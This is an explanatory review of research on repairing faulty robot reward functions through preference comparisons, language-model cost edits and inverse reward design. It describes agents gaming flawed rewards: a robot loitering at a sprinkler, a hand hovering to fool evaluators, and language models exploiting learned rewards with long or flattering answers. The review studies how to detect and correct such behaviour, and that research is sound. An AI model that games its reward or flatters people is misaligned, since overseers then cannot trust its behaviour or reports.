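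In other systems, a failure that the software can detect triggers the correction. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) describes a two-armed robot whose motion planner reports collisions and objects that are out of reach. A vision-language model then adds a constraint, for example that one arm cannot reach the knife in its holder, and the robot plans again. This edit corrects the planner's information about the world without changing the goal.

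*CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) has a language model write the whole cost function for a sampling-based planner, including terms it invents. For a pushing task, the cost might add up the object's squared distance from its target, a penalty for every moment without contact and a penalty for effort. The planner runs ten times a second and the language model about once a second. After a set number of failed attempts, the language model reads a log of what happened and can change the weights or the contact strategy. It can also correct the physical model, for instance by raising its estimate of an object's mass if the object moved less than predicted.

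This choice is useful because putting more weight on reaching the target would not correct a wrong mass. The system also stores cost functions that led to success and reuses them for similar tasks. This saves time, but a cost function that worked in one scene may omit something that matters in the next.

Software that revises the cost function only when a task fails will miss mistakes made during successful tasks. If a robot finishes its task but breaks a glass on the way, the software records a success and leaves the cost function unchanged, even though a person watching would object at once.

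*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses side effects with a simple, fixed penalty for moving any object that the task did not require the robot to move. A vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, divides a task into stages and writes costs for each by combining terms from a library of 12. In one stage of placing a blackboard eraser on a box, the goal is for the gripper to hold the eraser 4.65 cm above the centre of the box's top. The stage ends when the eraser is within 10 mm of that point. The robot first tries the program in a simulated copy of the scene. If the attempt fails, the model receives six snapshots of it and revises the program.

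In one trial, the model's cost function for the final stage still penalized the robot for not holding the eraser, so the robot never let go. Given this result, the model deleted that penalty and added a stage for the eraser to settle, and the next attempt succeeded.

Lu and colleagues ran four tasks ten times each. The first program succeeded in 26 of the 40 trials, or 65%. One round of revision brought the total to 34, two rounds to 36 and five rounds to 39, or 97.5%. A trial counts as a success in these totals if any attempt up to that point worked.

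The cumulative success rate would also rise if the model ignored the snapshots and wrote a new program each time. First-attempt success rates ranged from 40% for tilting a cup to 90% for placing the eraser. If every new attempt at a task had the same chance of success as the first, the expected cumulative rates would be about 84.5% after two attempts, 92% after three and 99% after six. The reported rates are 85%, 90% and 97.5%. The eraser trial shows that feedback can identify a specific mistake, but the cumulative rates do not show that revising a program works better than starting again.

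The library made a clearer difference. Without it, the model had to write its own cost terms, and first attempts succeeded in 35% of trials instead of 65%. However, the library limits the model to objectives that the library can measure. It has no term for noise, for example, so a person who wanted the cup put down quietly would have no direct way to get that result.

With two rounds of revision, the method reached a 90% success rate, compared with 77.5% for CoRAL. The comparison is approximate because Lu and colleagues rebuilt CoRAL from its published description, as its code was not fully available. Both figures come from four short tasks with success criteria that the researchers wrote in advance, such as pushing a box at least 60 mm. They do not measure how well the systems respond to a person who dislikes the way a robot completes a task.

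Lu and colleagues then took 20 programs that had worked in simulation and ran each twice on a real arm, with the objects in different places. The programs succeeded in 32 of the 40 runs. Most failures in the gripping tasks came from a poor grasp, probably because the friction in the model did not match that of real objects. A 3D-printed cup slipped out of a grip that the simulator had predicted would hold. Giving the cup-holding term more weight in the cost function would not have helped, because in the simulator the robot was already holding the cup.

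## Experiments that repair a reward from preference comparisons

Choosing the better of two clips is easier than correcting a robot in words or by pushing its arm, because a correction requires some idea of what the robot should have done instead. OpenAI's backflip experiment used such choices to learn an entire reward, but an engineer usually has a written reward already, and much of it may be right. Two groups have therefore used preference comparisons to learn only a correction to the written reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tests this on robot arms, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill) tests it on simulated tasks in which optimising the written reward leads to very bad behaviour.

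### The written reward plus a correction

Both groups start from the same equation:

intended reward = written reward + correction

The equation holds for any two rewards, since the correction is the difference between them. The equation helps only when the correction is easier to learn than the intended reward. For the delivery robot choosing between routes A, B and C, the written cost handles distance and carpet correctly, so the correction is a penalty of 20 for breaking a vase and zero for everything else. Learning the whole reward from comparisons would also require learning how much a metre of travel and a metre of carpet should count.

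If the written reward contains nothing useful, the advantage disappears. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by starting from a neural network that assigned random rewards. The correction then had to cancel those rewards as well as describe the task, and the method did not reach near-optimal performance. They suggest learning from scratch in such cases.

### How one round of repair works

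Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It needs a written reward and a reference policy, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the written one.
2. Run the new policy and the reference policy the same number of times.
3. Ask a person to compare every trajectory from one policy with every trajectory from the other.
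4. Fit a neural network, g, to all the judgements so far and add its output to the original written reward.

The method assumes that people usually prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward but make more mistakes when the totals are close. The probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

where R is the total of the written reward and the correction along a trajectory. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Cao and colleagues also use. The standard way to fit it is to choose the reward that makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms, so their method minimises

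L = L_pref + λ₁ × mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × mean[g(τ_better)²]

g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory, and L_pref is small when the corrected reward agrees with people's choices. The first mean covers the pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and it penalizes any correction to either trajectory. The second covers the pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, and it penalizes a correction to the trajectory that the person preferred. Fixing a wrong ranking therefore incurs the least penalty when the correction lowers the reward of the worse trajectory. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as judgements accumulate, so enough evidence can still outweigh these penalties.

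Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy always takes route C. Rewards are minus costs, so the written reward is −10 for A, −14 for B and −17 for C, and the trained robot takes A. A person compares A with C and prefers C, because A breaks the vase. The correction has to overcome the gap of 7 between A and C, and it can do this by lowering A's reward or raising C's.

| Correction | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Robot's next choice | Regret |
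|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise C by 8 | −10 | −14 | −9 | C | 3 |
| Lower A by 8 | −18 | −14 | −17 | B | 0 |

Both corrections put C ahead of A by 1, so both give the person's choice a probability of 73% and have the same L_pref. With λ₂ = 1, raising C adds 8² = 64 to the total, while lowering A adds nothing. The method lowers A, and the robot switches to B, the best route, even though nobody has compared B with anything. Raising C would only have taught the robot to copy its reference policy. In the next round, the person prefers B to C. The written reward already ranks B above C, so the correction does not change.

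Lowering the reward for bad behaviour works well when the written reward is too high, for example because someone forgot a penalty, but less well when the written reward for the best option is too low. If the written cost had penalised B by 10 too much, B would have a reward of −24. Once A's reward dropped to −18, the robot would choose C, as its reference policy does, and no later comparison would involve B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example in which their method beats the reference policy but never finds the best option.

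In practice the network corrects the reward for individual steps, but a preference between two whole trajectories doesn't reveal which step was at fault. The network could penalise breaking the vase or entering the corridor where the vase stands, and either would explain the person's choice.

### Results on four simulated tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues' benchmark and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes.

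| Task | Fault in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Pays the robot for standing at a sprinkler, where dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Imitates a model of human driving | 361 |
| Epidemic | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
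| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a simple automatic controller | 1,521 |

They compared their method with learning a reward from scratch and with their own version of Cao and colleagues' method. They also tested both of these with an added penalty for straying from the reference policy, and tested the penalty without preference comparisons. The penalties came from *Correlated Proxies*, and the researchers used the true reward to choose the best one for each task, which helped the competing methods. The method that learned from scratch could also use trajectories from the reference policy.

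The main results are averages over three independent runs with different random seeds. After two rounds, Preference-Based Reward Repair had a much higher true reward than every other method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the traffic task, it tied with learning from scratch. By the end of the experiments, it matched or beat the other methods and outperformed its own reference policy on all four tasks.

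When the reward was learned from scratch, performance often rose and fell as more comparisons came in. In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward counted every moment spent at any tomato, because trajectories that visited more tomatoes had always been preferred, so the robot stood still at one of them. The repair method didn't have to learn the tomato rule, because the written reward already had it right and was wrong only about the sprinkler.

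Three runs are few for methods whose results vary this much, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more and averaged the middle five of the nine. Their method was then significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than it after the comparisons began. Because computing was limited, the extra runs covered fewer rounds on all tasks except tomatoes, so the claims about final performance still rest mainly on three runs.

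The researchers chose each network's size and learning rate using comparisons that included behaviour from a policy trained on the true reward. An engineer wouldn't have those comparisons, so all the methods might do worse in practice. The researchers tuned the methods that learn from scratch in the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour repair.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. With only the standard loss, performance was lower and less stable on all four tasks. In the tomato task, the correction raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, so the robot copied that policy and left the other tomatoes dry. Removing just one of the two extra terms hurt performance only in the epidemic and glucose tasks. Adding the new loss to Cao and colleagues' method matched the full method's efficiency only in the traffic task, which suggests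 that the comparison with a reference policy also matters.

The method also worked with some written rewards that were too low. In the glucose task, the written reward penalises good treatment for being expensive, and the method still did best. It also recovered when the tomato reward penalised visits to some of the tomatoes, although it needed more comparisons. A similar test on the epidemic task is less convincing. The researchers made the penalty for critical cases 20 times too small and called the resulting reward pessimistic, but shrinking a penalty makes a reward too high.

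Finally, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards. These performed well with new random seeds, and longer training gave equal or better results in the traffic and epidemic tasks. In the glucose task, much longer training eventually made the true reward fall. The repaired reward was therefore still a proxy, and the longer training exposed faults that the original rounds of repair had missed. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. An engineer could instead respond to the decline with another round of comparisons, but would first have to notice it without measuring the true reward.

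### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the best policy under the repaired reward is the same as in the previous round, it is at least as good as the reference policy. In that case, people have already compared the two policies. Because the policy is the best under the repaired reward, none of its trajectories can rank below one from the reference policy. The repaired reward also matches every judgement people made, so people cannot have ranked any of those trajectories lower either.

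The proof needs strong assumptions. People must never make mistakes, and they must judge trajectories by regret, not total reward. They must compare every trajectory that either policy could produce, all from the same starting state, and the correction must fit all their judgements. Training must also find the best policy for each reward. In the experiments, the judgements were noisy, reflected total reward and covered only a sample of trajectories, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the results.

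The theorem also guarantees little if the reference policy is poor. In one test, the researchers used an untrained, randomly initialised policy as the reference, and their method performed about as well as before. They think the reference policy mainly needs to show people behaviour that differs from the trained policy's in useful ways. This is encouraging for engineers who have no good policy to start from, but it also means the theorem probably doesn't explain the good results.

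A second theorem bounds the total regret over T rounds by an amount that grows roughly with √T. It assumes that a trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum of known features. It applies to a different version of the method, which sometimes drops the reference policy and instead compares the two policies whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Finding that pair is intractable for complex rewards, so the researchers switched this step off in the four main tasks. The bound therefore doesn't cover the version they tested there.

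The other version was tested in three random environments with only six states each, where regret grew more slowly than √T. These tests used a smaller margin of uncertainty than the theorem's, which was so wide that the method would never have ruled out any policy. Even where the bound applies, it only matches an earlier bound for learning from preferences, up to constants, so the evidence that repair needs fewer comparisons comes from the experiments.

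### Corrections for a robot arm

Cao and colleagues fit their correction with the standard loss, without a reference policy. Their system compares short clips of the robot's own recent behaviour, and a program usually picks the clip with the higher total true reward. The correction network receives the written reward as an input and can add or subtract at most 1 per time step. This limit keeps the correction from overwhelming the written reward, but it also restricts what the correction can repair. It could not subtract 20 when a vase breaks, though it could make the delivery robot take route B by subtracting 1 at each of five steps along route A.

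The starting reward can be handwritten, generated by a language model or learned from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues tested all three kinds on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each. With each kind as the starting point, policies learned faster than with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from preferences. On two of the tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door, policies trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but reached 100% with the correction.

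Keeping the starting reward fixed also worked better than retraining it. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a reward learned from demonstrations on preferences, the button-pressing robot stalled at about 20% success, and the network almost stopped changing once the training objective switched. When they kept the same reward fixed and learned a separate correction, the robot reached 100%.

They then used simulation to train policies for a real Franka arm, again with artificial preferences, and ran the policies on the arm without further training. The starting reward for reaching a cube measured distance along only one axis. The starting rewards for pushing a cube and for picking one up and moving it measured only how close the hand was to the cube. A reaching trial succeeded if the hand came within 5 cm of the cube, and a trial of either other task succeeded if the cube ended within 5 cm of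 its goal. The table shows success rates on the real arm for policies from three points in training.

| Task | Training steps (thousands) | PEBBLE | Starting reward plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50, 100, 150 | 33.3%, 93.3%, 95.0% | 45.0%, 93.3%, 100.0% |
| Push | 400, 600, 800 | 40.0%, 50.0%, 90.0% | 41.6%, 70.0%, 95.0% |
| Pick and reach | 400, 600, 800 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 85.0%, 95.0% |

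The differences at the end of training are small for the first two tasks and very large for the third. Cao and colleagues report 100 trials for each success rate, but 100 trials cannot produce a rate of 33.3%. All the percentages are consistent with 60 trials, which would make the final gaps for reaching and pushing three trials each.

These experiments show that the learned rewards can produce policies that work on a real arm. They are weaker evidence about specification gaming, because the starting rewards were incomplete but did not lead the robot away from the task. A robot that maximises closeness to a cube will hover beside it, which is useless in itself but is also the first step towards picking it up.

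### When a correction beats starting from scratch

The picking task shows how much a partly correct reward can help. People can't prefer a clip of a robot lifting a cube until the robot has lifted it at least once. A robot that learns from scratch may wave its arm about for a long time, while one with a handwritten reward for approaching the cube soon gets near it. Demonstrations gave Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking arm some of the same help.

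Correcting a handwritten reward also depends less on good feedback than learning from scratch does. In the simulated button task, Cao and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the judgements. The method that corrected a handwritten reward then succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for one that learned from scratch. With 15% reversed, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

The starting reward can be misleading and still be usable. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a handwritten reward, rewarding the robot for moving away from the goal, and it still learned to press the button every time. But on the door task, the reversed reward made learning slower than starting from scratch. A reward that GPT-5 wrote for a walking robot caused a milder version of this problem. It added up scores for speed, posture and height, so a robot standing still at the right height received half the maximum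 reward. The correction had to cancel that incentive first, and the robot learned more slowly than with a simple handwritten penalty for leaning over.

A correction is much harder to learn if the written reward leads the robot away from everything worth comparing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found this when they applied Cao and colleagues' approach to the tomato task. The robot went straight to the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips to the sprinkler. The better trips passed more tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. Their version used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so this tests the idea rather than Cao and colleagues' exact system. The result still explains why a reference policy can help even if it performs badly.

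The traffic task shows that repair doesn't always have an advantage. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not explain the tie, but the task may need few comparisons, since their method repaired a different faulty traffic reward in a single round.

### Doubts about the judgements

In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, a program rather than a person chose between the trajectories in each pair. It based its choices on the true reward but made random errors, more often when the two trajectories had nearly equal reward. When the researchers doubled this noise in the tomato task, a pair that the program had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time, and performance dropped.

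Real mistakes may be worse because they aren't random. The evaluators who watched a robot hand hover in front of an object repeatedly approved the same illusion, and a correction trained on their comparisons would fit that preference like any other. If the person watching the delivery robot can't see the vase, A will look better than C in every comparison.

Cao and colleagues ran one test with people, in which five volunteers chose between clips of a simulated arm opening a window, with a limit of 400 choices. The arm again learned faster with a correction than with PEBBLE. The screen also showed each clip's total reward as a guide. The volunteers didn't always follow it, but we can't tell from this test how well they would have done without it.

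The formula that turns choices into rewards may also be wrong. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) question the usual assumption that people judge a clip by the reward collected during it. They propose that people judge by regret, and report that this predicted human choices better.

Suppose the intended cost is 1 per metre. In one clip, the delivery robot drives 2 metres straight towards its destination. In another, it drives 1 metre the wrong way. The second clip has the lower cost, but most people would prefer the first. The first clip's regret is 0, while the second's is 2, because the robot has wasted a metre and must drive another to get back. A method that assumes people judge clips by adding up rewards would start to change the written cost, even though it already matches the intended one.

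The damage might be limited. In a predictable environment without discounting, a clip's negative regret equals its total reward plus the change, from its start to its end, in the best total reward still available. A correction that learned exactly this change would be a form of potential-based shaping, so it would leave the best policy unchanged, but a network trained on a limited number of clips will learn it only roughly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, study this confusion between how good a decision was and how much reward it earned.

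Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid most of the problem by comparing whole trajectories, since the two ways of judging agree when both trajectories start and end in the same place and the environment is predictable. But whole trajectories make it harder to work out which step was bad. In the glucose task, they were also so long that the researchers cut each one into three parts. Cao and colleagues' clips last only 50 time steps, so the objection applies more directly to them.

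A learned reward may be wrong even when the judgements behind it are correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* warns that rewards learned from simple choices often depend on features that happened to accompany the preferred behaviour, and fail when that coincidence ends. A correction that penalised the corridor instead of the broken vase would fail in this way. The paper proposes asking people for a reason as well as a choice. The reason "It broke the vase" would identify the problem, while hundreds more comparisons from the same building might not. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes a related problem in language models, which exploit learned rewards with long or flattering answers.

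The comparisons also take a lot of work. At the speed of the evaluator in OpenAI's backflip experiment, one round of the epidemic task would take up to seven hours. An expert would probably need much longer, because each trajectory is a record of 192 daily decisions. The 6,241 pairs come from only 158 trajectories, so ranking or scoring the individual trajectories might be quicker, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test this.

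Neither group compared its method with having an engineer watch the robot fail and edit the reward by hand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that manual repair is slow and needs expertise that many designers lack. That is plausible for insulin doses or epidemic policy, but less so for a car that stops on a slip road and never joins the motorway. An engineer might need only one clip to see that the reward should count journey time, and that edit would take far less effort than judging 361 pairs of trajectories.

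## Experiments with robots that treat the written objective as evidence

Most repairs depend on somebody noticing a fault or thinking of one in advance. A robot could instead assume that its written objective is incomplete. If the engineer who wrote the delivery robot's cost function was working in a room without vases, the missing vase penalty shows only that the engineer didn't consider vases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea in inverse reward design, a method in which the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and takes into account the setting the designer had in mind.

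They compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

### From one written reward to many possible intentions

The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the design setting, where the intended reward determines what counts as good. Let v be the written weights, w a candidate for the intended weights, and M the design setting. If w is right, the probability that the designer writes v is

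P(v | w, M) = exp(β w · φ(v)) ÷ Z(w)

Here φ(v) lists the average feature totals of the robot's behaviour when it plans with v in M, so w · φ(v) is the intended reward for that behaviour. Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β w · φ(v′)) over every reward v′ that the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after seeing the written reward:

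P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) × P(w)

where P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. The number β stands for the designer's skill. At β = 0, designers write rewards at random, and as β grows they almost always write one that works in the design setting.

Suppose the engineer wrote the delivery robot's cost function for a room with only two routes. Route B is 14 m long, and route C is 11 m long, including 3 m of carpet. With the written cost of 2 per metre of carpet, the robot takes route B. For simplicity, suppose also that half the cost functions the engineer could have written lead to B and half lead to C. The last two columns show the probability that the engineer writes a cost function that leads to B.

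| Intended cost per metre of carpet | Intended cost of B | Intended cost of C | Skilled engineer (β = 1) | Unskilled engineer (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 11 | 5% | 43% |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | 95% | 57% |
| 5 | 14 | 26 | Over 99.9% | 77% |

The robot doesn't treat 2, the carpet weight the engineer wrote, as special, and 5 fits the evidence slightly better. The robot learns only that the weight is probably above 1, because B is the right route for any weight above 1. If it assumes the engineer is unskilled, it learns much less.

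The robot learns nothing about vases from the cost function. The design room had none, so the vase weight has nothing to multiply, and changing it would not change the table. If vase weights of 0, 5 and 20 were equally probable before the robot read the cost function, they are equally probable afterwards.

The example also shows why the normalising constant, Z(w), matters. B has no carpet, so its cost is 14 in every row and the numerator never changes. Everything the robot learns about carpet comes from Z(w), which compares B with what the engineer could have had instead.

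Z(w) is easy to calculate for two routes, but in general the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Five weights with ten possible values each give 100,000 planning problems, and continuous weights give infinitely many. One of the two approximations Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried draws a limited sample of rewards, plans with each, and sums over that sample instead of over every possible reward.

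The other approach borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot plans with the written reward in the design setting, then treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations. With β = 3, the delivery robot would act as though it had watched three people carry parcels along B. The normalising constant in this approach compares B with other trajectories instead of comparing the written reward with other rewards.

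### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot still has to choose a route without knowing the vase weight. Maximising the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so a robot that does this ignores how uncertain the weights are. If it gives a vase weight of 0 a probability of 80%, and weights of 5 and 20 a probability of 10% each, the average is 2.5. Route A, which is 10 m long and breaks a vase, has an average cost of 12.5, and the robot takes it.

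Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the lowest worst-case cost. With vase weights of 0, 5 and 20, A costs 10, 15 or 30, so its worst-case cost is 30. The worst-case cost is 14 for B and 17 for C. The robot takes B and incurs no regret, even though nobody has mentioned vases. If the candidates also include a weight of 25 on cable damage, route D has a worst-case cost of 37, and the robot avoids that too. If an engineer had added only a vase penalty, the robot would have taken D.

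Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning depends on the point from which the robot measures costs. If the robot measures each route relative to B, then B always costs 0 and A costs anything from −4 to +16. A's worst case is +16, so the robot takes B. If it measures relative to A, then A always costs 0 and B costs anything from −16 to +4. B's worst case is +4, so the robot takes A and breaks the vase. The candidates and their rankings are the same in both calculations.

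Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average behaviour in the design setting, and the total reward available across all trajectories. The average behaviour in the design setting worked best. For the delivery robot, that would mean measuring from B. They suspect this is because their test settings resembled the design settings, and that other situations may need a different reference point.

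They also had to decide whether to pick one worst candidate for the whole trajectory or choose the worst again at each step. Suppose one candidate in the sample assigns a penalty of 20 for damaging vases and none for cables, and another assigns 25 for cables and none for vases. A route that damages both has a worst-case penalty of 25 if the robot applies one candidate throughout, but 45 if it chooses at each step. Choosing at each step was much more reliable in their tests, probably because a small sample may not contain any candidate that penalises every hazard.

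### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid world in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared robots that planned with the written reward as given against robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and counted how often each kind entered lava.

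In the side-effects experiment, the robot could identify all four kinds of cell, including lava. When it followed the written objective literally, it drove through lava on its way to the target. With inverse reward design, it avoided lava, because every possible lava weight would have produced the same behaviour on a map without lava.

Another experiment gave the robot two sensors that agreed about every cell in the design setting. On the test map, the first sensor read lava as the target and the second read it as grass. A literal robot whose written reward relied on the first sensor went to the lava, which is a small model of specification gaming. A reward based on the second sensor would have worked just as well in the design setting, so the cautious robot headed for a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

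The hardest experiments hid the terrain types from the robot. For each cell, it received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of them directly indicated lava. The designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. The cautious robot then avoided lava about as well as in the simpler experiments, because many weightings of the 50 numbers fitted the design setting equally well and some of them penalised lava.

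In the other version, a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depended on its output. All the methods did worse. The classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target, and the inference had to recover both a suitable reward and the uncertainty about it from already classified terrain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present these results as bar charts without exact rates. Their only measure was whether the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The unfamiliar terrain was always dangerous, so the experiments could not show any harm from too much caution. The written rewards in the two simpler experiments were random draws, not people's attempts to describe a task. The researchers had also used those two set-ups to choose their planning method.

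### Tuning a cost function one room at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* makes the engineer's job easier by allowing a separate reward for each test environment, even if the rewards contradict each other. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In this method, the robot treats each written reward as evidence and multiplies together the likelihoods from all of them to work out which intended rewards fit.

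Suppose an engineer wants the robot to treat breaking a vase as equivalent to 20 m of extra travel, a penalty of 20. In one room, the robot can break a vase on a 10 m route or avoid it on a 14 m route, so any penalty above 4 correctly makes it avoid the vase. In another room, the routes are 10 m and 40 m, so any penalty below 30 correctly makes it break the vase. The engineer might write 100 for the first room and 0 for the second. Averaging these gives 50, which would make the robot take the 40 m route in the second room. If the robot instead treats both numbers as evidence of how the engineer wants it to behave in each room, it can infer that the intended penalty is probably between 4 and 30.

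The researchers tested this with people recruited online, who moved sliders to set the weights. In a grid world, 30 participants tuned rewards for five maps, separately or jointly. Another 60 tuned weights for a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The four weights covered distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Every difference in the results table favours separate tuning. F compares the difference between the two methods with the remaining variation, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a difference.

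| Measure | Grid world | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in new environments | F(1,30) = 10.32, p < 0.01 | F(1,59) = 38.66, p < 0.0001 |
| Regret when joint tuning also used the inference | F(1,30) = 15.33, p < 0.001 | F(1,59) = 54.68, p < 0.0001 |
| Time taken | F(1,30) = 4.61, p = 0.04 | F(1,59) = 10.97, p < 0.01 |
| Ease of use | F(1,30) = 33.63, p < 0.0001 | F(1,59) = 40.76, p < 0.0001 |

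Across both studies, separate tuning took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret on average. Jointly tuned rewards did worse even when the robot also treated them as evidence, so the inference alone did not produce the benefit.

In three follow-up grid-world experiments with 80 participants each, separate tuning had smaller advantages, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every map contained all five, participants still had to balance them all at once, and when each contained only two, both methods were easy. Separate tuning saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

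Participants finished a map faster when many different rewards produced the right path on it, but the robot learned less from their answers and its later regret was higher.

The researchers showed participants the correct path in every environment and asked them to reproduce it. Real designers have to decide for themselves what the robot should do, and the study doesn't show whether separate tuning helps with that. The researchers also planned with the average of the posterior instead of the worst case, so they tested whether people can specify weights more easily, not whether the robot avoids hazards people forgot.

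### Looking for cases where the candidates disagree

A robot can ask the designer about the parts of the reward it is uncertain about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of questions, each asking the designer to pick the best of a few rewards. In the paper's example, the user of a flight-buying assistant wants cheap flights but dislikes stopovers and overnight travel. She writes a reward that correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, and doesn't notice that it ignores overnight travel. From this reward, the assistant can infer only that the $7 flight is the best one available. If it asks her to choose between two rewards that would buy worse flights, a $6 overnight one and an $8 daytime one, she picks the second, which reveals that she dislikes overnight travel.

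The method chooses the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | intended reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. Subtracting the second term removes questions that are unpredictable only because the designer would be guessing.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight shopping and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects. In one experiment, five questions using small random sets of rewards were enough to achieve lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain helped further. However, the simulated designers made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed, and real people might find some of the comparisons difficult.

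As Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that asks only about its design environment cannot learn the weight of a feature that environment lacks. The delivery robot, for example, cannot learn about vases by asking about a design room that has none. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot therefore proposes new environments, and the designer writes a reward for each.

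Suppose the remaining vase weights are 5 and 20. A room with a 14 m detour doesn't distinguish them, because both weights send the robot round the vase. With a 25 m detour, a weight of 5 gives the direct route a cost of 15 and the robot breaks the vase, while a weight of 20 gives it a cost of 30 and the robot goes round. A cost function written for that room would show which weight is right. He and Dragan's method searches a large set of simulated environments for ones like this, again using information gain.

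"Assisted Robust Reward Design" tests a method that chooses informative environments in which a designer can check and revise the reward. The task was to merge a simulated car into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most difficult ones, measured by how close the other cars and traffic cones were (p < 0.05). Crowded roads were repetitive, and earlier versions of the reward had often dealt with them already. One of the informative environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

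Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. With no intended reward for comparison, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused the fewest violations on average. The experts also gave some of the worst ratings to behaviour that broke none of the seven rules, including near misses, so an engineer who searched only for rule violations would not have found those cases.

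The method can only propose environments that the simulator can produce, so it will never propose a room with a vase if the simulator has no vases. He and Dragan assume that the development environments include everything the robot will meet in use.

### How cautious the robot should be

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A delivery robot might likewise avoid a new ramp that would shorten its journey. If every route contains something new, the robot may not move at all.

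How cautious the robot is also depends on which candidate weights the engineer allows. If the largest possible vase weight is 3, A's worst case is 13 and the robot still breaks the vase. If the list runs up to 1,000, the robot would drive almost a kilometre out of its way to avoid one vase. The engineer no longer has to choose an exact vase penalty but still has to choose a sensible range for it.

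Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest minimising the worst-case loss across all rewards that fit the feedback. In planning, that loss is regret. With vase weights of 0, 5 and 20, regret is 0, 1 and 16 respectively for route A, 4, 0 and 0 for B, and 7, 3 and 3 for C. B has the smallest maximum regret, 4, so the robot takes it. This avoids the problem with reference points because regret compares a route with the best one available under the same candidate reward.

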